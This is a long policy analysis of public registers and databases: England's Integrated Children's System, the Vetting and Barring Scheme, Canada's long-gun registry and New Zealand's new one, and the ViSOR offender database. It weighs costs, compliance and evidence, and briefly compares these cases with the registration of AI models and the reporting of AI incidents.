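|---|---|---|
| Direct work per child per month | 4 h | 9 h 25 min |
| Other work per child per month (recording, meetings, travel) | 4 h 30 min | 13 h 13 min |
| Average caseload | 21 children | 14 children |
| Average reported working week | 45 h | 46 h |
| Hours a month the caseload would need | 179 | 317 |
| Hours a month available | 195 | 199 |

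The later estimates, in which direct work more than doubled, can't be right. A social worker with 14 such children would have needed 317 hours a month and had only 199. Holmes and colleagues warn that people in focus groups tend to recall their most demanding cases. Their figures are therefore equally weak as evidence that ICS left more time for children or that it took up most of the working week.

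### How much was the system's fault?

Defenders of ICS replied, fairly, that social workers' records had been bad before it. Inspectors and inquiries, including Laming's, had repeatedly criticised how staff assessed children and recorded their findings. A form with a question about whether anyone has seen the child at least reminds a tired social worker to go and look. Deadlines also protect families who might otherwise wait months for a visit.

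Local software and staffing were also partly to blame. In 20 of the 47 focus groups that Holmes and colleagues held in 2007–08, staff said they often lost work when the system crashed as they typed. Two councils didn't have enough computers. Some of the extra desk work, such as preparing cases for the new panels that had to approve each placement, had nothing to do with ICS. Bell and colleagues found councils tied to expensive software that they could not alter.

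But staff in five councils all skipped the middle of the same form, which local faults can't easily explain. The national design made the form too long for the time allowed, and poor software and short staffing made the problem worse.

### Loosening the rules

Pressure for change came from another death, that of a toddler known as Baby P in the London borough of Haringey in August 2007. When the trial ended in November 2008, newspapers reported that ICS was keeping social workers away from families. Ministers set up the Social Work Task Force, an expert group on the state of the profession, and it made a review of ICS one of its first priorities. Social workers told it that performance targets sometimes led them to put quantity and process ahead of quality. During 2009 the government relaxed the national requirements and gave councils more freedom to simplify their systems, though councils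 whose suppliers controlled the software could make less use of that freedom.

Two years later, in the interim report of her child protection review, Eileen Munro criticised ICS systems for having nowhere for a child to tell their own story or for staff to summarise a family's history, according to Digital Health's *Liquidlogic responds to Munro Review* (2011). In her final report, she wrote that keeping records to demonstrate compliance had become "too dominant" and had obscured the importance of relationships with families. She wanted the government to abolish fixed deadlines for assessments because they distorted practice, but to keep the principle of timeliness and apply it to the whole process of helping a child. Digital Health's *Munro review calls for new ICT systems* (2011) reported that she also called for new, more flexible software that social workers would help design and that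 would support a narrative of the child's case.

Munro's conclusions were not independent of the earlier research. White had sat on the Task Force, and she and Wastell both belonged to Munro's working group on technology, as did Jackie Rafferty, one of the evaluators of the pilots. The agreement between these reports is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The diaries and the ratings of completed forms are better evidence, and they support a more modest version of the same criticism.

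Social workers still spent long hours at their computers after the rules were loosened. The British Association of Social Workers (BASW, 2023) reported that 350 respondents spent an average of 29 hours of a 45-hour week, or 65%, on a computer or paperwork. These figures are self-reported and cover more than case recording.

People who design report forms for AI incidents face the same trade-off. Fixed fields for the model, the date and the type of harm let analysts count and compare reports, but a failure that nobody foresaw may fit none of the categories and can only be explained in free text. An engineer who must fill in 20 compulsory boxes before a legal deadline has the same reasons as a social worker to complete them quickly without explaining what happened.

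## The Vetting and Barring Scheme: a plan to register millions of adults

The Vetting and Barring Scheme would have held records about adults who worked with children or with vulnerable adults, such as care-home residents, whereas ContactPoint and the Integrated Children's System held records about children themselves. The government expected 11.3 million people to register. Ministers halted registration in June 2010, six weeks before it was due to open, and Parliament later repealed the scheme, except for two much smaller lists of people whom the state bars from such work.

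### Soham and the Bichard Inquiry

In August 2002 Ian Huntley, a school caretaker, murdered two ten-year-old girls, Holly Wells and Jessica Chapman, in the Cambridgeshire town of Soham. Police in Humberside, where he used to live, had dealt with several allegations that he had committed sexual offences. None had led to a conviction, and the school that hired him did not learn of them. After his trial the government asked Sir Michael Bichard, a former senior civil servant, to examine how the Humberside and Cambridgeshire forces had handled information.

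Bichard reported in June 2004. The Department for Education and Skills' notes on the *Safeguarding Vulnerable Groups Act 2006* (2006) list the faults he found. Police forces differed in what they disclosed, and employers made inconsistent decisions about the information they received. A criminal record certificate was certain to be accurate only on the day it was issued. Officials kept three inconsistent lists of barred people, and tended to add people only after they had done harm. Bichard recommended a central body to run a register of people who wished to work with children.

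The government introduced a bill in February 2006, soon after reports that people with convictions for sexual offences had been working in schools. It became law that November.

### A list of barred people and a register of everyone else

The Act set up an expert body, soon renamed the Independent Safeguarding Authority (ISA), to take over barring decisions from ministers. It would keep one list of people barred from working with children and another for vulnerable adults. The most serious offences led to an automatic bar. In other cases the ISA could weigh evidence that had never reached a court, such as a report from a former employer, and the person facing the bar could respond.

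A barred list names a small minority of people, and an employer can take on anyone who isn't on it. A register of approved people has to include every teacher, nurse and Scout leader, and none of them can start work until they have applied and officials have run their checks.

The register's one real advantage was that it would let officials act on new information about people who had already been checked. Suppose police caution a swimming coach for assaulting a child. Her club checked her record two years ago and has no reason to check it again. If she were on the register, officials would know that she worked with children. They would tell the ISA about the caution and, if the ISA barred her, alert any club that had asked for updates. Officials can't predict which coach the police will caution, so they would need a record of every coach.

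Paid workers would pay a single £64 fee to register, and volunteers would register for free. Registration would mean only that the ISA knew of no reason to bar someone, and many employers would still need a separate criminal record certificate. The Home Office's revised *Vetting and Barring Scheme Guidance* (2010) gives the example of a 38-year-old man with three old convictions for violence who wants a job steering teenagers away from crime. The ISA would note that he had no convictions from the past 15 years and had never offended against a child, but the example doesn't cover whether he would get the job.

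### How coverage reached 11 million

The Act covered "regulated activity", which included teaching, caring for or supervising children, and almost any job in a school or care home that involved contact with the people there. People had to register only if they did such work "frequently" or intensively, and MPs argued over both tests.

*Safeguarding Vulnerable Groups* (Keter and Almandras, 2010), a House of Commons Library briefing, describes Parliament's debate over what counted as occasional contact. Ministers at first treated contact as occasional if it happened less than once a month, or on no more than five days in a row. The Conservative MP Maria Miller pointed out that a firm could therefore run a five-day holiday club in a school with unmonitored staff. Annette Brooke, a Liberal Democrat, shared the worry and thought that if there was a loophole, Parliament should err towards less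 flexibility. The government tightened the test to three days in any 30, or any overnight stay. "Frequently" kept its dictionary meaning, which official guidance interpreted as once a month or more.

In July 2006, some MPs also wanted to drop the frequency test in certain cases, so that barred people would commit an offence even by doing occasional work. Parmjit Dhanda, a junior education minister, resisted. He asked whether they really wanted to prosecute a barred aerobics teacher because a 16-year-old sometimes turned up to an adult class. In October, after representations from the children's charity NSPCC and others, he proposed making it an offence for a barred person to do regulated work even once.

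By then the government had tabled 207 amendments and 23 new clauses for a single evening's debate. One MP said this left less than a minute for each. The changes extended the scheme to foster carers, chatroom moderators, drivers who took vulnerable adults on day trips, charity trustees, and councillors responsible for social services. Ministers could add groups later by order, with Parliament's approval. Dhanda declined to limit this power to new technology, because outside organisations might ask for other additions.

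Miller put the bill's coverage at almost 10 million people before these additions. The Home Office later estimated 11.3 million, almost 20% of the population according to The Independent's *School protection register is flawed*. Bichard called the figure "astonishing", though he thought it irrelevant as long as children were protected.

### Why the scope kept growing

There was a case for each of these additions. Some abusers do look for work that brings them close to children, and an MP could always describe one who would slip through a particular gap, but it was much harder to describe the harm done by including one more group.

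Suppose a minister must decide whether 100,000 occasional volunteers have to register. If registering takes each of them an hour, together they lose about 60 years of full-time work. If the minister exempts them and one of them assaults a child, there may be an inquiry into that decision. If he includes them, no inquiry will look into the lost hours, or the youth club that closed because two helpers gave up. He therefore risks blame for exempting people, while the harm from including them falls on others. Registrants would also pay for the scheme. Dhanda said their fees would fund the whole barring body, including its computers. If half of the 11.3 million were paid workers, they would have paid about £360 million in total.

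These incentives also explain why the opposition didn't restrain the government. Miller warned against using a sledgehammer to crack a nut, yet she had demanded that ministers close the holiday-club gap. An MP looks diligent for finding a loophole but may have to justify defending one after the next murder. Legislators who set the thresholds for registering AI models could face similar pressure.

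This account is an inference from the debates, since no minister admitted to acting out of fear of blame. Ministers may have cared more about children's safety than about paperwork. They also refused some extensions, despite strong pressure to widen the scheme. For example, they rejected an amendment that would have treated everyone who worked with children alike, whatever their job, arguing that a teacher barred for hitting a pupil might safely work as a dental receptionist.

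### The football run and Singleton's review

The debate shifted in the summer of 2009, when the scheme's burdens reached people who could command attention. Children's authors, including Philip Pullman and Michael Morpurgo, objected to being vetted before they could visit schools. The Independent reported that some parents who regularly drove children to football matches faced fines of £5,000 if they failed to register. The children's secretary, Ed Balls, asked Sir Roger Singleton to check whom the scheme should cover. Singleton chaired the ISA, so he was reviewing a scheme that his own organisation helped to run.

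In *Drawing the Line*, Singleton (2009) distinguished private arrangements from organised ones. He argued that the state should not intervene when parents use their own judgement to choose a babysitter or share the school run. When a school or club chooses the adult, parents lose that control, so he thought registration should apply if contact is regular enough. He proposed raising the "frequent" test from once a month to once a week, and the "intensive" test from three days in 30 to four days in a month. Overnight work would still count. The government accepted all his recommendations but kept the monthly test for health and personal care.

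The table applies the Home Office's *Vetting and Barring Scheme Guidance* (2009) and its 2010 revision to some ordinary cases.

| Case | Rules in October 2009 | Rules in March 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Parent drives children every week on a rota run by the club | Must register | Must register |
| Parent does the same every fortnight | Must register | Exempt |
| Parent drives every week on a rota that parents run themselves | Exempt | Exempt |
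| Author visits a different school every week | Must register | Exempt |
| Family hosts a foreign exchange pupil for two weeks, with the agreement of the pupil's parents | Must register | Exempt |
| Podiatrist treats care-home residents every fortnight | Must register | Must register |

The first and third cases could involve the same driver, car and children. Singleton accepted that a club's rota could gradually become a private arrangement, and that the duty to register would end when parents took it over. His principle is sensible, but it depends on who organised the journey, which has little to do with how dangerous the driver is.

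His changes moved the main threshold from monthly to weekly contact but reduced the estimate by about two million (less than a fifth), to between 9 and 9.5 million. Most of the people covered evidently saw children or vulnerable adults every week, so no plausible adjustment to the frequency test would have made the register small.

### What evidence each side had

Supporters feared that any gap would let a dangerous person through. That fear was reasonable after Soham, where the police had held information that never reached the school. Dhanda told MPs that in one year criminal record checks had stopped about 25,000 people who might otherwise have taken unsuitable jobs. That figure counts interrupted applications, and nobody knows how many of those applicants would have hurt anyone. It also came from the existing checks, so it doesn't show what a register would have added.

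Singleton supported a weekly test by pointing out that abusers often build trust with a child and the parents over time. He admitted that someone could avoid registering by working slightly less than once a week and still get to know a child. Neither he nor the people he consulted knew of any child abused by a host family on a school exchange. This evidence is useful but limited, since children may not report abuse and no one had searched systematically for cases.

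Opponents claimed that the scheme treated millions of innocent people as suspects and that it would drive away volunteers. Evidence can't settle the first claim, but a survey that Singleton cites shows how some parents felt. About 1,800 parents replied through a confederation of parent-teacher associations. Of these, 92% opposed compulsory registration for private arrangements, but 76% wanted it when parents couldn't choose the carer themselves. These parents chose to reply, so they may not represent others, but their answers suggest that many objected to the scheme's reach rather than to vetting itself.

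There was surprisingly little evidence for the second claim. Singleton cites research on volunteering in Scottish sport in which disclosure checks ranked twelfth of 14 concerns, far below lack of time. However, "too much paperwork" ranked fifth, and some people who chose it may have been thinking of vetting. A low-ranked reason can also matter at this scale. If registration had put off just 1% of 9.3 million people, 93,000 would have stayed away. No one could measure the real effect because registration never began.

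Registering more people would also have led to more mistakes. Miller told the Commons that the Criminal Records Bureau had wrongly marked 3,000 people as having criminal records, which she put at 0.03% of cases. At the same rate, about 3,400 of the 11.3 million registrants would have been affected, and each could have lost a job over someone else's crime.

### What Parliament dropped and what it kept

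On 15 June 2010 Theresa May, home secretary in the new coalition government, stopped registration before it opened. She said people had been "assumed to be guilty, in a sense" until they proved otherwise. The barred lists stayed in force, as did employers' duty to report people they had removed for harming a child or vulnerable adult.

In the *Vetting & Barring Scheme Remodelling Review* (2011), officials from three departments recommended scrapping the register but keeping a central barring body. Their central claim about volunteers was that the scheme would have deterred well-meaning adults, which they stated as fact without giving figures. They argued more convincingly that employers might rely on a state check instead of taking up references and supervising staff.

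The review also reported that the ISA was barring about 200 people a month without a single registrant, so barred lists didn't need a universal register to function. A register might still have brought other cases to light sooner. The monthly figure also included people who weren't trying to work with children, since certain serious offences led to a bar whatever the offender's job.

The explanatory notes to the *Protection of Freedoms Act 2012* (2012) quote the coalition's promise to return the regime to "common sense levels". The Act repealed registration and continuous monitoring. It kept the two barred lists and criminal record checks, but narrowed the range of work closed to barred people. Ministers merged the ISA with the Criminal Records Bureau to form the Disclosure and Barring Service.

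The narrower scheme reopened some of the gaps that MPs had worked to close. The review gave a Sunday school helper and a maintenance worker in a children's hospital as examples of roles outside the scheme. If a barred teacher applied to help at a Sunday school, the church could ask for a criminal record check but could not find out that he was barred. If the bar was based on a former employer's report, the check might show nothing. The review acknowledged that risks could increase and left employers to weigh them.

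Barring schemes of some kind had existed since 1926, and they continued after the plan to register everyone else was abandoned. Some people still support registration for small groups of staff who work with especially vulnerable children. In 2018 IICSA, the public inquiry into child sexual abuse in England and Wales, recommended that care staff in children's homes register with an independent body, which would set standards for training and conduct and have the power to enforce them.

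## Canada's long-gun registry: cost, compliance and repeal

Canada completed a gun registry similar in scale to the register of adults that England stopped before anyone could join. Owners had registered about 7 million rifles, shotguns and handguns by 2012, when Parliament ended the duty to register ordinary rifles and shotguns and ordered officials to destroy the records. The registry is the nearest precedent for a register of AI models or chips because it listed objects and their owners.

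### A licence for the owner, a certificate for the gun

Canada began requiring handgun registration in 1934. The Firearms Act of 1995 extended registration to long guns, the ordinary rifles and shotguns that hunters and farmers keep. Owners had until January 2001 to get a licence and until January 2003 to register every gun, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Department of Justice — Costs of Implementing the Canadian Firearms Program* (2002).

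Anyone who wanted to buy guns needed a personal licence. Applicants had to pass a safety test and a background review, and officials notified their spouse or partner. A computer checked licence holders against police incident reports every day, and a match could lead an official to review the licence.

To register a gun, the owner filed its physical details, such as the make, serial number and action (the loading mechanism). The owner also had to report any change of address or ownership. At first the form required more detail than the Act did.

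Suppose a court bans a man from having guns after he attacks his wife. The police know from his licence that he probably owns some. If the registry lists four and he hands over three, they know to look for another, but they wouldn't know about a fifth that he never registered. The Supreme Court upheld both the licensing and registration parts of the law in 2000. It reasoned that without registration, officials couldn't check that a person who received a gun had a licence, according to the *Canadian Firearms Program Evaluation* (2010) by the RCMP, the national police force, which by then ran the registry.

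### From C$2 million to C$946 million

The Department of Justice told Parliament in 1995 that the programme would cost C$119 million over five years and bring in C$117 million in fees, leaving taxpayers to pay C$2 million. The estimates then rose repeatedly. The last row of the table comes from the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canadian Firearms Program* (2006).

| Date | Total spending | Period covered |
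|---|---|---|
| November 1994, forecast | C$119 million | First five years |
| May 1998, forecast | C$544 million | 1995 to 2003 |
| February 2000, forecast | C$764 million | 1995 to 2003 |
| May 2000, forecast | Over C$1 billion | 1995 to 2005 |
| March 2005, reported | C$1,045 million | 1995 to 2005 |

The net cost to March 2005, after C$99 million in revenue, was C$946 million. This was 473 times the forecast, but the ratio is misleading because the forecast was the small difference between two large numbers. Spending was about nine times the amount forecast, over a period twice as long. Revenue was only C$18 million below the 1995 forecast, although it took twice as long to collect, so nearly all of the overrun came from spending. The auditors also blamed low fees, but fees fell furthest short of later, much more optimistic forecasts, such as C$419 million by 2003.

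The original estimate also left out C$126 million that the government had earmarked for prisons and parole because the Act lengthened sentences for gun crimes. The department did not tell Parliament about this money.

These totals cover the whole firearms programme, including licensing and safety training, so calling this a billion-dollar gun registry is wrong. Parliament began voting separate money for registration only in 2005–06, after ministers had capped it at C$25 million a year. For 2008–09, the RCMP planned to spend C$22.3 million of the programme's C$86.5 million on registration, or about C$3 for each registered gun, including handguns. Maclean's, in *RCMP report*, relayed a much lower figure of C$1.1 million to C$3.6 million a year for the entire programme. That cannot be right given the RCMP's own accounts, though it may be an estimate of what long guns alone added to the cost.

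### How the costs grew

Officials designed the computer system before they had settled the rules. Parliament passed the Act in 1995, but the regulations took effect only in December 1998. Each change to a form or procedure meant changing the software, and by 1999 the department had issued more than 1,000 change orders. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that even a small change to a form typically took three to six months and cost millions of dollars. Some of the complexity came from collecting details that might help criminal investigators but weren't needed to run the registry.

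The department had expected errors or omissions in 20% of licence applications and 40% of registrations, but about 90% of the forms had them. Staff had to correct these forms, and many required contacting the owner. The department had already raised its estimate of the cost of registering a person's first gun from C$4.60 to C$16.28.

Politics also raised the programme's cost to the federal government. Five provinces, including Alberta and British Columbia, declined to administer the programme, so the federal government had to set up its own offices there. Alberta also challenged the law in court. The government waived fees for people who hunted for food, partly in response to Aboriginal and treaty rights, and cut other fees to encourage owners to comply. In 2004 it abolished the fees for registering and transferring guns.

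The department concluded in 2001 that its three-year-old computer system was too expensive to adapt and ordered a replacement, again while Parliament was considering changes to the law. The replacement had a budget of C$32 million. By 2006 its expected cost had passed C$90 million and it still wasn't working, according to the Government of Canada's *New management has fixed some inherited problems but serious issues remain* (2006). Delays accounted for about a third of the cost. By March 2005 the two systems had together cost about C$264 million, a quarter of all spending on the programme.

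The Treasury Board Secretariat, which oversees federal spending, replied that everyone had understood the first estimates would change. That is a fair defence of the 1994 forecast, since no one had built such a registry before, but it doesn't justify how the department reported later forecasts. From 1995 to 2002, the department obtained only about 30% of the programme's money through Parliament's main annual vote, compared with 90% for its other programmes. It obtained the rest through supplementary requests, in which it gave MPs little information beyond the programme's name.

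### Guns already in people's homes

A dealer can register a new gun when selling it, but officials depend on owners to register the guns they already have, and can't easily tell who hasn't done so. A compute registry would have a similar problem with chips that companies have already bought.

By 1999 owners had registered fewer than 3% of an estimated 7 million guns. The government responded with advertising, simpler forms and lower fees, and it accepted incomplete descriptions. These measures at least raised the count. In February 2003, just after the deadline, the justice minister told Parliament that 1.9 million owners had licences and had registered more than 6 million guns (openparliament.ca).

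Nobody knew what share of the guns had been registered. The department had estimated the total at 7 million, then 5.9 million, then 7.9 million. Six million registrations would mean 76% compliance on the highest estimate and over 100% on the lowest.

Accepting incomplete forms also moved the work of checking them into the future. The department planned to verify each gun's details when it changed hands, and by October 2004 it had verified 27% of them. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada looked at almost 142,000 older registrations that officials checked for the first time after that date:

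| Detail | Share needing correction |
|---|---|
| Make | 12% |
| Action | 9% |
| Serial number | 3% |
| Legal class | 0.1% |

The records were therefore good enough to show what kind of licence an owner needed, but less reliable for tracing a particular gun. If 3% of 7 million guns had wrong serial numbers, a search for any of about 210,000 guns could fail or lead to the wrong owner. This estimate is rough because the guns people sell may not be typical.

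The checks also had weaknesses. Volunteers, such as dealers and gun club members, did many of them after a three-hour course with no test, and could verify their own guns. Staff did others by telephone. The operator also struggled to keep track of gun owners. In one mailing, 23% of notices cancelling registrations came back undelivered.

The registry's operator did not always learn what happened to guns after it revoked their certificates. Between July and October 2005, it revoked the certificates of 2,653 guns because their owners' licences had expired, but it did not know the status of 62% of the guns. It had no power to collect them. The police did, but they were not required to report guns in their possession until October 2008.

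From 2006, a Conservative government that opposed the registry offered owners repeated amnesties. Interviewees told the RCMP's evaluators that the amnesties led many owners to believe they no longer had to register.

### What the police used it for

Supporters often said that police consulted the registry 10,000 or 11,000 times a day. The RCMP's daily averages show what officers were looking up:

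| Type of search | 2004 | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 1,820 | 2,397 | 6,722 |
| Address | 42 | 1,434 | 2,606 |
| Serial number | 130 | 143 | 271 |
| Other | 95 | 117 | 207 |
| Total | 2,087 | 4,091 | 9,806 |

Candice Hoeppner, the Conservative MP who sponsored a repeal bill, called the headline figure misleading, according to PembinaValleyOnline's *Candice Hoeppner responds to RCMP report*. Many forces had set up their computers to search the firearms database whenever an officer looked someone up in the main police database. The criminologist Gary Mauser also objected, in evidence to MPs published by openparliament.ca (2010), that the total covered the whole online firearms system, not just long guns.

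Marty Cheliak, who ran the programme for the RCMP, accepted that some name searches were automatic. But he pointed out in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #15 for Public Safety and National Security* that police searched for people 66 million times in the main database in 2008 and only 2.3 million times in the firearms system. Most searches of the main database had therefore not triggered a search of the firearms system. Officers also could not search for an address through the main database, he said, and had to search the firearms system directly, which they did 941,000 times that year.

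His second point is good evidence of deliberate use, but the rise in address searches from 42 a day to 1,434 within a year gives some reason for doubt. It looks more like a few large forces connecting their dispatch systems than thousands of officers changing their habits.

The serial number searches are the best measure of what the gun registry added, because police could not have done them without a register of guns. For many of the other searches, police could have used the list of licence holders to see that a gun owner lived at an address. Police made 271 serial number searches a day in 2009, or about 99,000 over the year, which was a small part of the total but still a substantial amount of detective work.

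In an RCMP survey, 81% of officers trained to use the online system agreed that its results had helped in major operations. A search that found no guns was less useful, because there could still be unregistered ones. Police began recording the guns they seized in late 2008, and only 46.5% of the long guns were registered. Seized guns aren't representative of all guns, since they come disproportionately from criminals and people in crisis.

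### Did it save lives?

The RCMP's evaluators collected coroners' records and found that gun deaths fell by about 12% between 2001 and 2004. They also reported the share of deaths by cause and type of gun. For every 100 gun deaths in 2001, there were 88 in 2004, with suicides falling from 79 to 67 and homicides staying at 19. Deaths from long guns fell from 72 to 61, and deaths from handguns from 25 to 23.

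The larger fall for long guns is what one would expect if the new registry worked, because owners had already been registering handguns for decades. But long guns and handguns are involved in different kinds of death, and four years is too short to separate an effect of the law from an existing trend. The evaluators also warned that other social and legal changes might have contributed to the fall.

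Most of the improvement was in suicides, which registration is poorly suited to prevent because registering a rifle does not make it less dangerous to its owner. Background checks and safe storage rules are more plausible explanations. Registration could still help when a doctor or relative reported a concern and police needed to know how many guns to remove. Cheliak testified that officials had revoked the certificates of about 7,000 long guns in 2009 for public safety reasons, though nobody knows how many of those guns would have been used to kill someone.

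In April 2012 an opposition MP told Parliament that licensing and registration together had saved an estimated 3,940 lives, according to openparliament.ca. He attributed the figure to the RCMP but did not explain the method. Ministers declared the registry ineffective against crime without producing a comparison. Neither claim isolates the effect of registering long guns. Owners across the country faced the same deadlines, so no province could serve as a control group, and the Act changed licensing, registration and criminal penalties together. The auditors complained in 2006 that the operator reported how many licences and certificates it issued without showing that they reduced deaths or injuries.

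### Repeal, and the fight over the records

The Conservatives first proposed ending long-gun registration in June 2006, but they lacked a majority. I-CONnect's *Cooperative Federalism Divides the Supreme Court of Canada* recounts that they won one in 2011 after promising in their manifesto to abolish the registry. The Ending the Long-gun Registry Act became law in 2012. Owners still needed licences, and handguns still had to be registered.

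Cost was a weaker argument for repeal by then than in 2002. Canada had already spent most of the money, and repeal could save at most the roughly C$22 million a year it was spending on all gun registration.

Administrative Law Matters' *Top court splits 5-4 on gun registry issue* reports that section 29 of the Act required officials to destroy the long-gun records as soon as feasible, including everything collected since 1998. Quebec wanted its own residents' records to start a provincial registry. It did not dispute Parliament's right to abolish the federal registry, but it argued that section 29 was really meant to stop provinces from continuing registration, because collecting the data again would be prohibitively expensive, as the lawyer Matthew Estabrooks explains.

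The Supreme Court of Canada (2015) rejected Quebec's claim by five votes to four. The majority held that Parliament's criminal law power, which had allowed it to create the registry, also allowed it to destroy the data. The court's three Quebec judges and Justice Abella dissented. According to York University's *In a Battle of the Doctrines, Division of Powers Trumps Cooperative Federalism* (2015), they relied on cooperative federalism, the principle that federal and provincial governments should work together where their powers overlap. Quebec was arguably a partner, since it had administered the programme within its borders.

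There is a reasonable case for deletion. Owners had supplied the information under threat of prosecution, for a purpose that Parliament had now rejected, and a stored copy could leak or be used for other purposes. But deletion made repeal much harder to reverse. A later government could have passed a new registration law within months, but it would have had to persuade millions of owners to fill in the forms again. Sealing the records for a fixed period would have protected owners from routine searches while making it easier to restore the registry, although opponents of the registry might reasonably have doubted that the records would stay sealed.

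### New Zealand starts again

New Zealand stopped registering ordinary guns in 1983 and relied on licensing their owners. A judge, Sir Thomas Thorp, recommended a full register in 1997, but Parliament did not legislate for one until June 2020, according to Scoop's *A New Firearms System Focused On Safety*. A gunman had murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch the year before. Opponents of the register predicted high costs, leaks and bad data. In a statement on Scoop, they cited official auditors who had found that an existing register of one category of gun was up to 15% inaccurate.

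New Zealand's new registry opened in June 2023 and is adding existing guns gradually. Owners must register when they buy a gun or ammunition, move house or renew their licence, and everyone else has until 31 August 2028, according to the Firearms Safety Authority (2025). This spreads out the work, which in Canada came in a rush before the deadline, but it also lets reluctant owners wait. The NZ Herald reported that only about 30% of the first 72,000 owners to register did so before they had to.

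New Zealand Police's *NZ gaining a complete picture of all lawfully-held firearms* (2026) reports that 63% of licence holders had registered 683,435 guns by June 2026. The Firearms Safety Authority's *Firearms Public Dashboard* (2026) shows 715,982 registered by the end of August. Police expect 1.1 million by mid-2028, assuming the remaining owners have about five guns each, as registered owners do. Owners who have not bought a gun in three years may have fewer, and those determined not to register may have more.

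New Zealand's Firearms Safety Authority says about one in three registered guns has needed a manual correction or update, and 1.7% are duplicates. Some duplicates arise when a gun's owner and the person storing it both register it. These figures count any kind of correction, and New Zealand is looking for errors earlier than Canada did, which may help explain why they look worse than Canada's. Staff inspect owners' gun safes at licence renewal and compare the contents with the registry.

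On 23 September 2026 the registry passed from the police to a new regulator, Firearms Safety and Education New Zealand. Nicole McKee, the minister responsible, argued that owners are more likely to comply and report problems if they trust the regulator (New Zealand Government, *New firearms system takes effect*, 2026). The new law also bars the regulator from adding information to the registry that regulations do not require (New Zealand Government, *Better firearm laws locked and loaded*, 2026). This limits scope creep, although ministers can still change the regulations. The police will continue to provide the regulator's IT support, so the separation is incomplete.

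## ViSOR and the Dutch youth reference index: databases that many staff did not use

Unlike Canada's long-gun registry, which Parliament voted to end, Britain's register of sexual and violent offenders and a Dutch index of young people at risk both stayed open for more than a decade, even though many of the staff meant to use them did not.

### Three services and one set of records

ViSOR, originally the Violent and Sex Offender Register, holds records on registered sex offenders and other violent or potentially dangerous people. Police forces began using it in 2005, the probation service in 2007 and the prison service in 2008. In England and Wales the three services manage these offenders jointly under Multi-Agency Public Protection Arrangements (MAPPA), and ViSOR was supposed to be their common case record. Each record can have up to 43 attachments, such as addresses, convictions, known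 associates and risk assessments.

The arrangements covered 97,050 people on 31 March 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Multi-Agency Public Protection Arrangements (MAPPA) Annual Report 2024/25* (2025). All but 1,411 of them were at Level 1, where one service manages the offender without formal joint meetings. At Levels 2 and 3, staff from several agencies meet to share what they know. A shared database matters most at Level 1, because staff there have no formal joint meeting in which to fill gaps in the record.

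HMI Probation and HMI Constabulary (2011), the official inspectors of probation and the police, audited 52 ViSOR records for their report *Putting the pieces together*. In 21 of them the offender's MAPPA level had changed but nobody had clearly recorded the change. Five listed no conviction. Staff in one area sometimes took more than ten months to add the minutes of a meeting, although the limit was ten working days. In 19 cases staff had exchanged information by phone, by email or in person, and used ViSOR only to note the exchange.

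The inspectors returned in 2015 and found the position "not very different", according to HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Joint arrangements to protect public from dangerous offenders improving, say inspectors*. The inspectorate's *Twenty years on, is MAPPA achieving its objectives?* (2022) judged that staff were actively using ViSOR to share information in only 38% of cases. The police added relevant information in almost all the cases inspected, at least where a specialist unit managed the offender. But none of the 67 probation practitioners interviewed used ViSOR directly. Eleven went through an administrator, four had access but never used it, and 52 didn't use it at all. In most prisons, only one or two people in a department could open it.

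### Why probation officers stayed out

In 2011 a probation officer who wanted to see a ViSOR record had to ask a senior colleague to open it. Two areas were piloting direct access. Problems with computer terminals had delayed one pilot, and officers in the other could read records but not add to them, so they still had to phone or email any updates to the police.

By 2022 more probation staff could have had their own access to ViSOR, but they needed police vetting first. According to staff records, about 2,000 people had the required clearance, though the national ViSOR team thought the true number was higher. The probation service employed 11,447 officers of various grades, so on the recorded figure roughly one in six could have logged in. Managers had hoped to have 14,000 users by the end of 2020. The service had also issued laptops that could open ViSOR only when plugged into a network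 cable in an office, and the pandemic had sent many staff home.

Vetting also carried a personal risk. Napo (2018), the probation officers' union, warned its members that anyone who failed could be redeployed, with very few roles to choose from. Employers had promised only that people who failed for reasons other than misconduct would keep a job of some kind. An officer with an old caution, or a relative in trouble with the police, had little reason to complete the form quickly.

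Four people had access to ViSOR but didn't use it, which suggests that lack of access was not the whole problem. Probation officers already kept their notes in a case management system called nDelius and resented entering them twice. They could mark an nDelius entry for export to ViSOR, but few did or knew when they should. One who had stopped doing it told the inspectors that sharing information this way "isn't something that is ever discussed or encouraged".

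Even some police officers, who had much easier access, avoided ViSOR in its early years. HMI Probation and HMI Constabulary found one area relying mainly on paper files and another on its own local database, partly because ViSOR was cumbersome and logged users out after 20 idle minutes. The police later made ViSOR their normal tool for managing sex offenders. This probably explains why their records are better, since police officers regularly reuse the files they update, whereas probation officers copy their notes into files that someone else uses.

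In two cases from the 2022 inspection, ViSOR lacked information that police or probation staff needed. A man whom the inspectors call Albert had served a sentence for murder and was at risk of attack, so police had a plan for responding if he rang them in an emergency. The plan stopped working when he moved house, because his probation officer didn't tell the police and ViSOR had no record of the new address. A sex offender called Daryl, who also had a history of domestic abuse, told his probation officer about a new relationship. She didn't pass this on, and assumed that the police would contact her if he came to their attention. Police had gone to his address several times after incidents with his partner, but nobody had recorded those visits on ViSOR.

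Better access for probation staff could have helped Albert, if his officer had then entered the address. It would not have been enough for Daryl, whose probation officer would still have found nothing about the visits because that information was in a different police system.

### The case for the locks

Police had good reasons to be careful about who could use ViSOR. A careless or corrupt user could reveal where a released murderer lives, which is the danger Albert had moved to escape. A login may also expose far more cases than an email about one offender would. Frazer (2021), in *Probation*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, described the vetting level as a minimum agreed by the police, prison and probation services, and said it had applied for over a decade.

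But probation officers supervise these offenders, so the police have to give them much of the same information. Officers without ViSOR access got it by email, so the vetting protected the database better than the information in it. HM Inspectorate of Probation also found probation staff emailing police officers who had left the team. A shared record would still have been available to whoever took over. ViSOR's supporters make this their main argument. London MAPPA, which runs the arrangements in the capital, credits ViSOR with the safe transfer of key information when high-risk people move between areas.

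The same tension affected ContactPoint, which required checks and training for every user, and it will affect AI incident reports that laws such as California's SB 53 restrict to officials with a need to know. Vetting works as a safeguard only if someone pays to process applications quickly; otherwise it unintentionally limits use.

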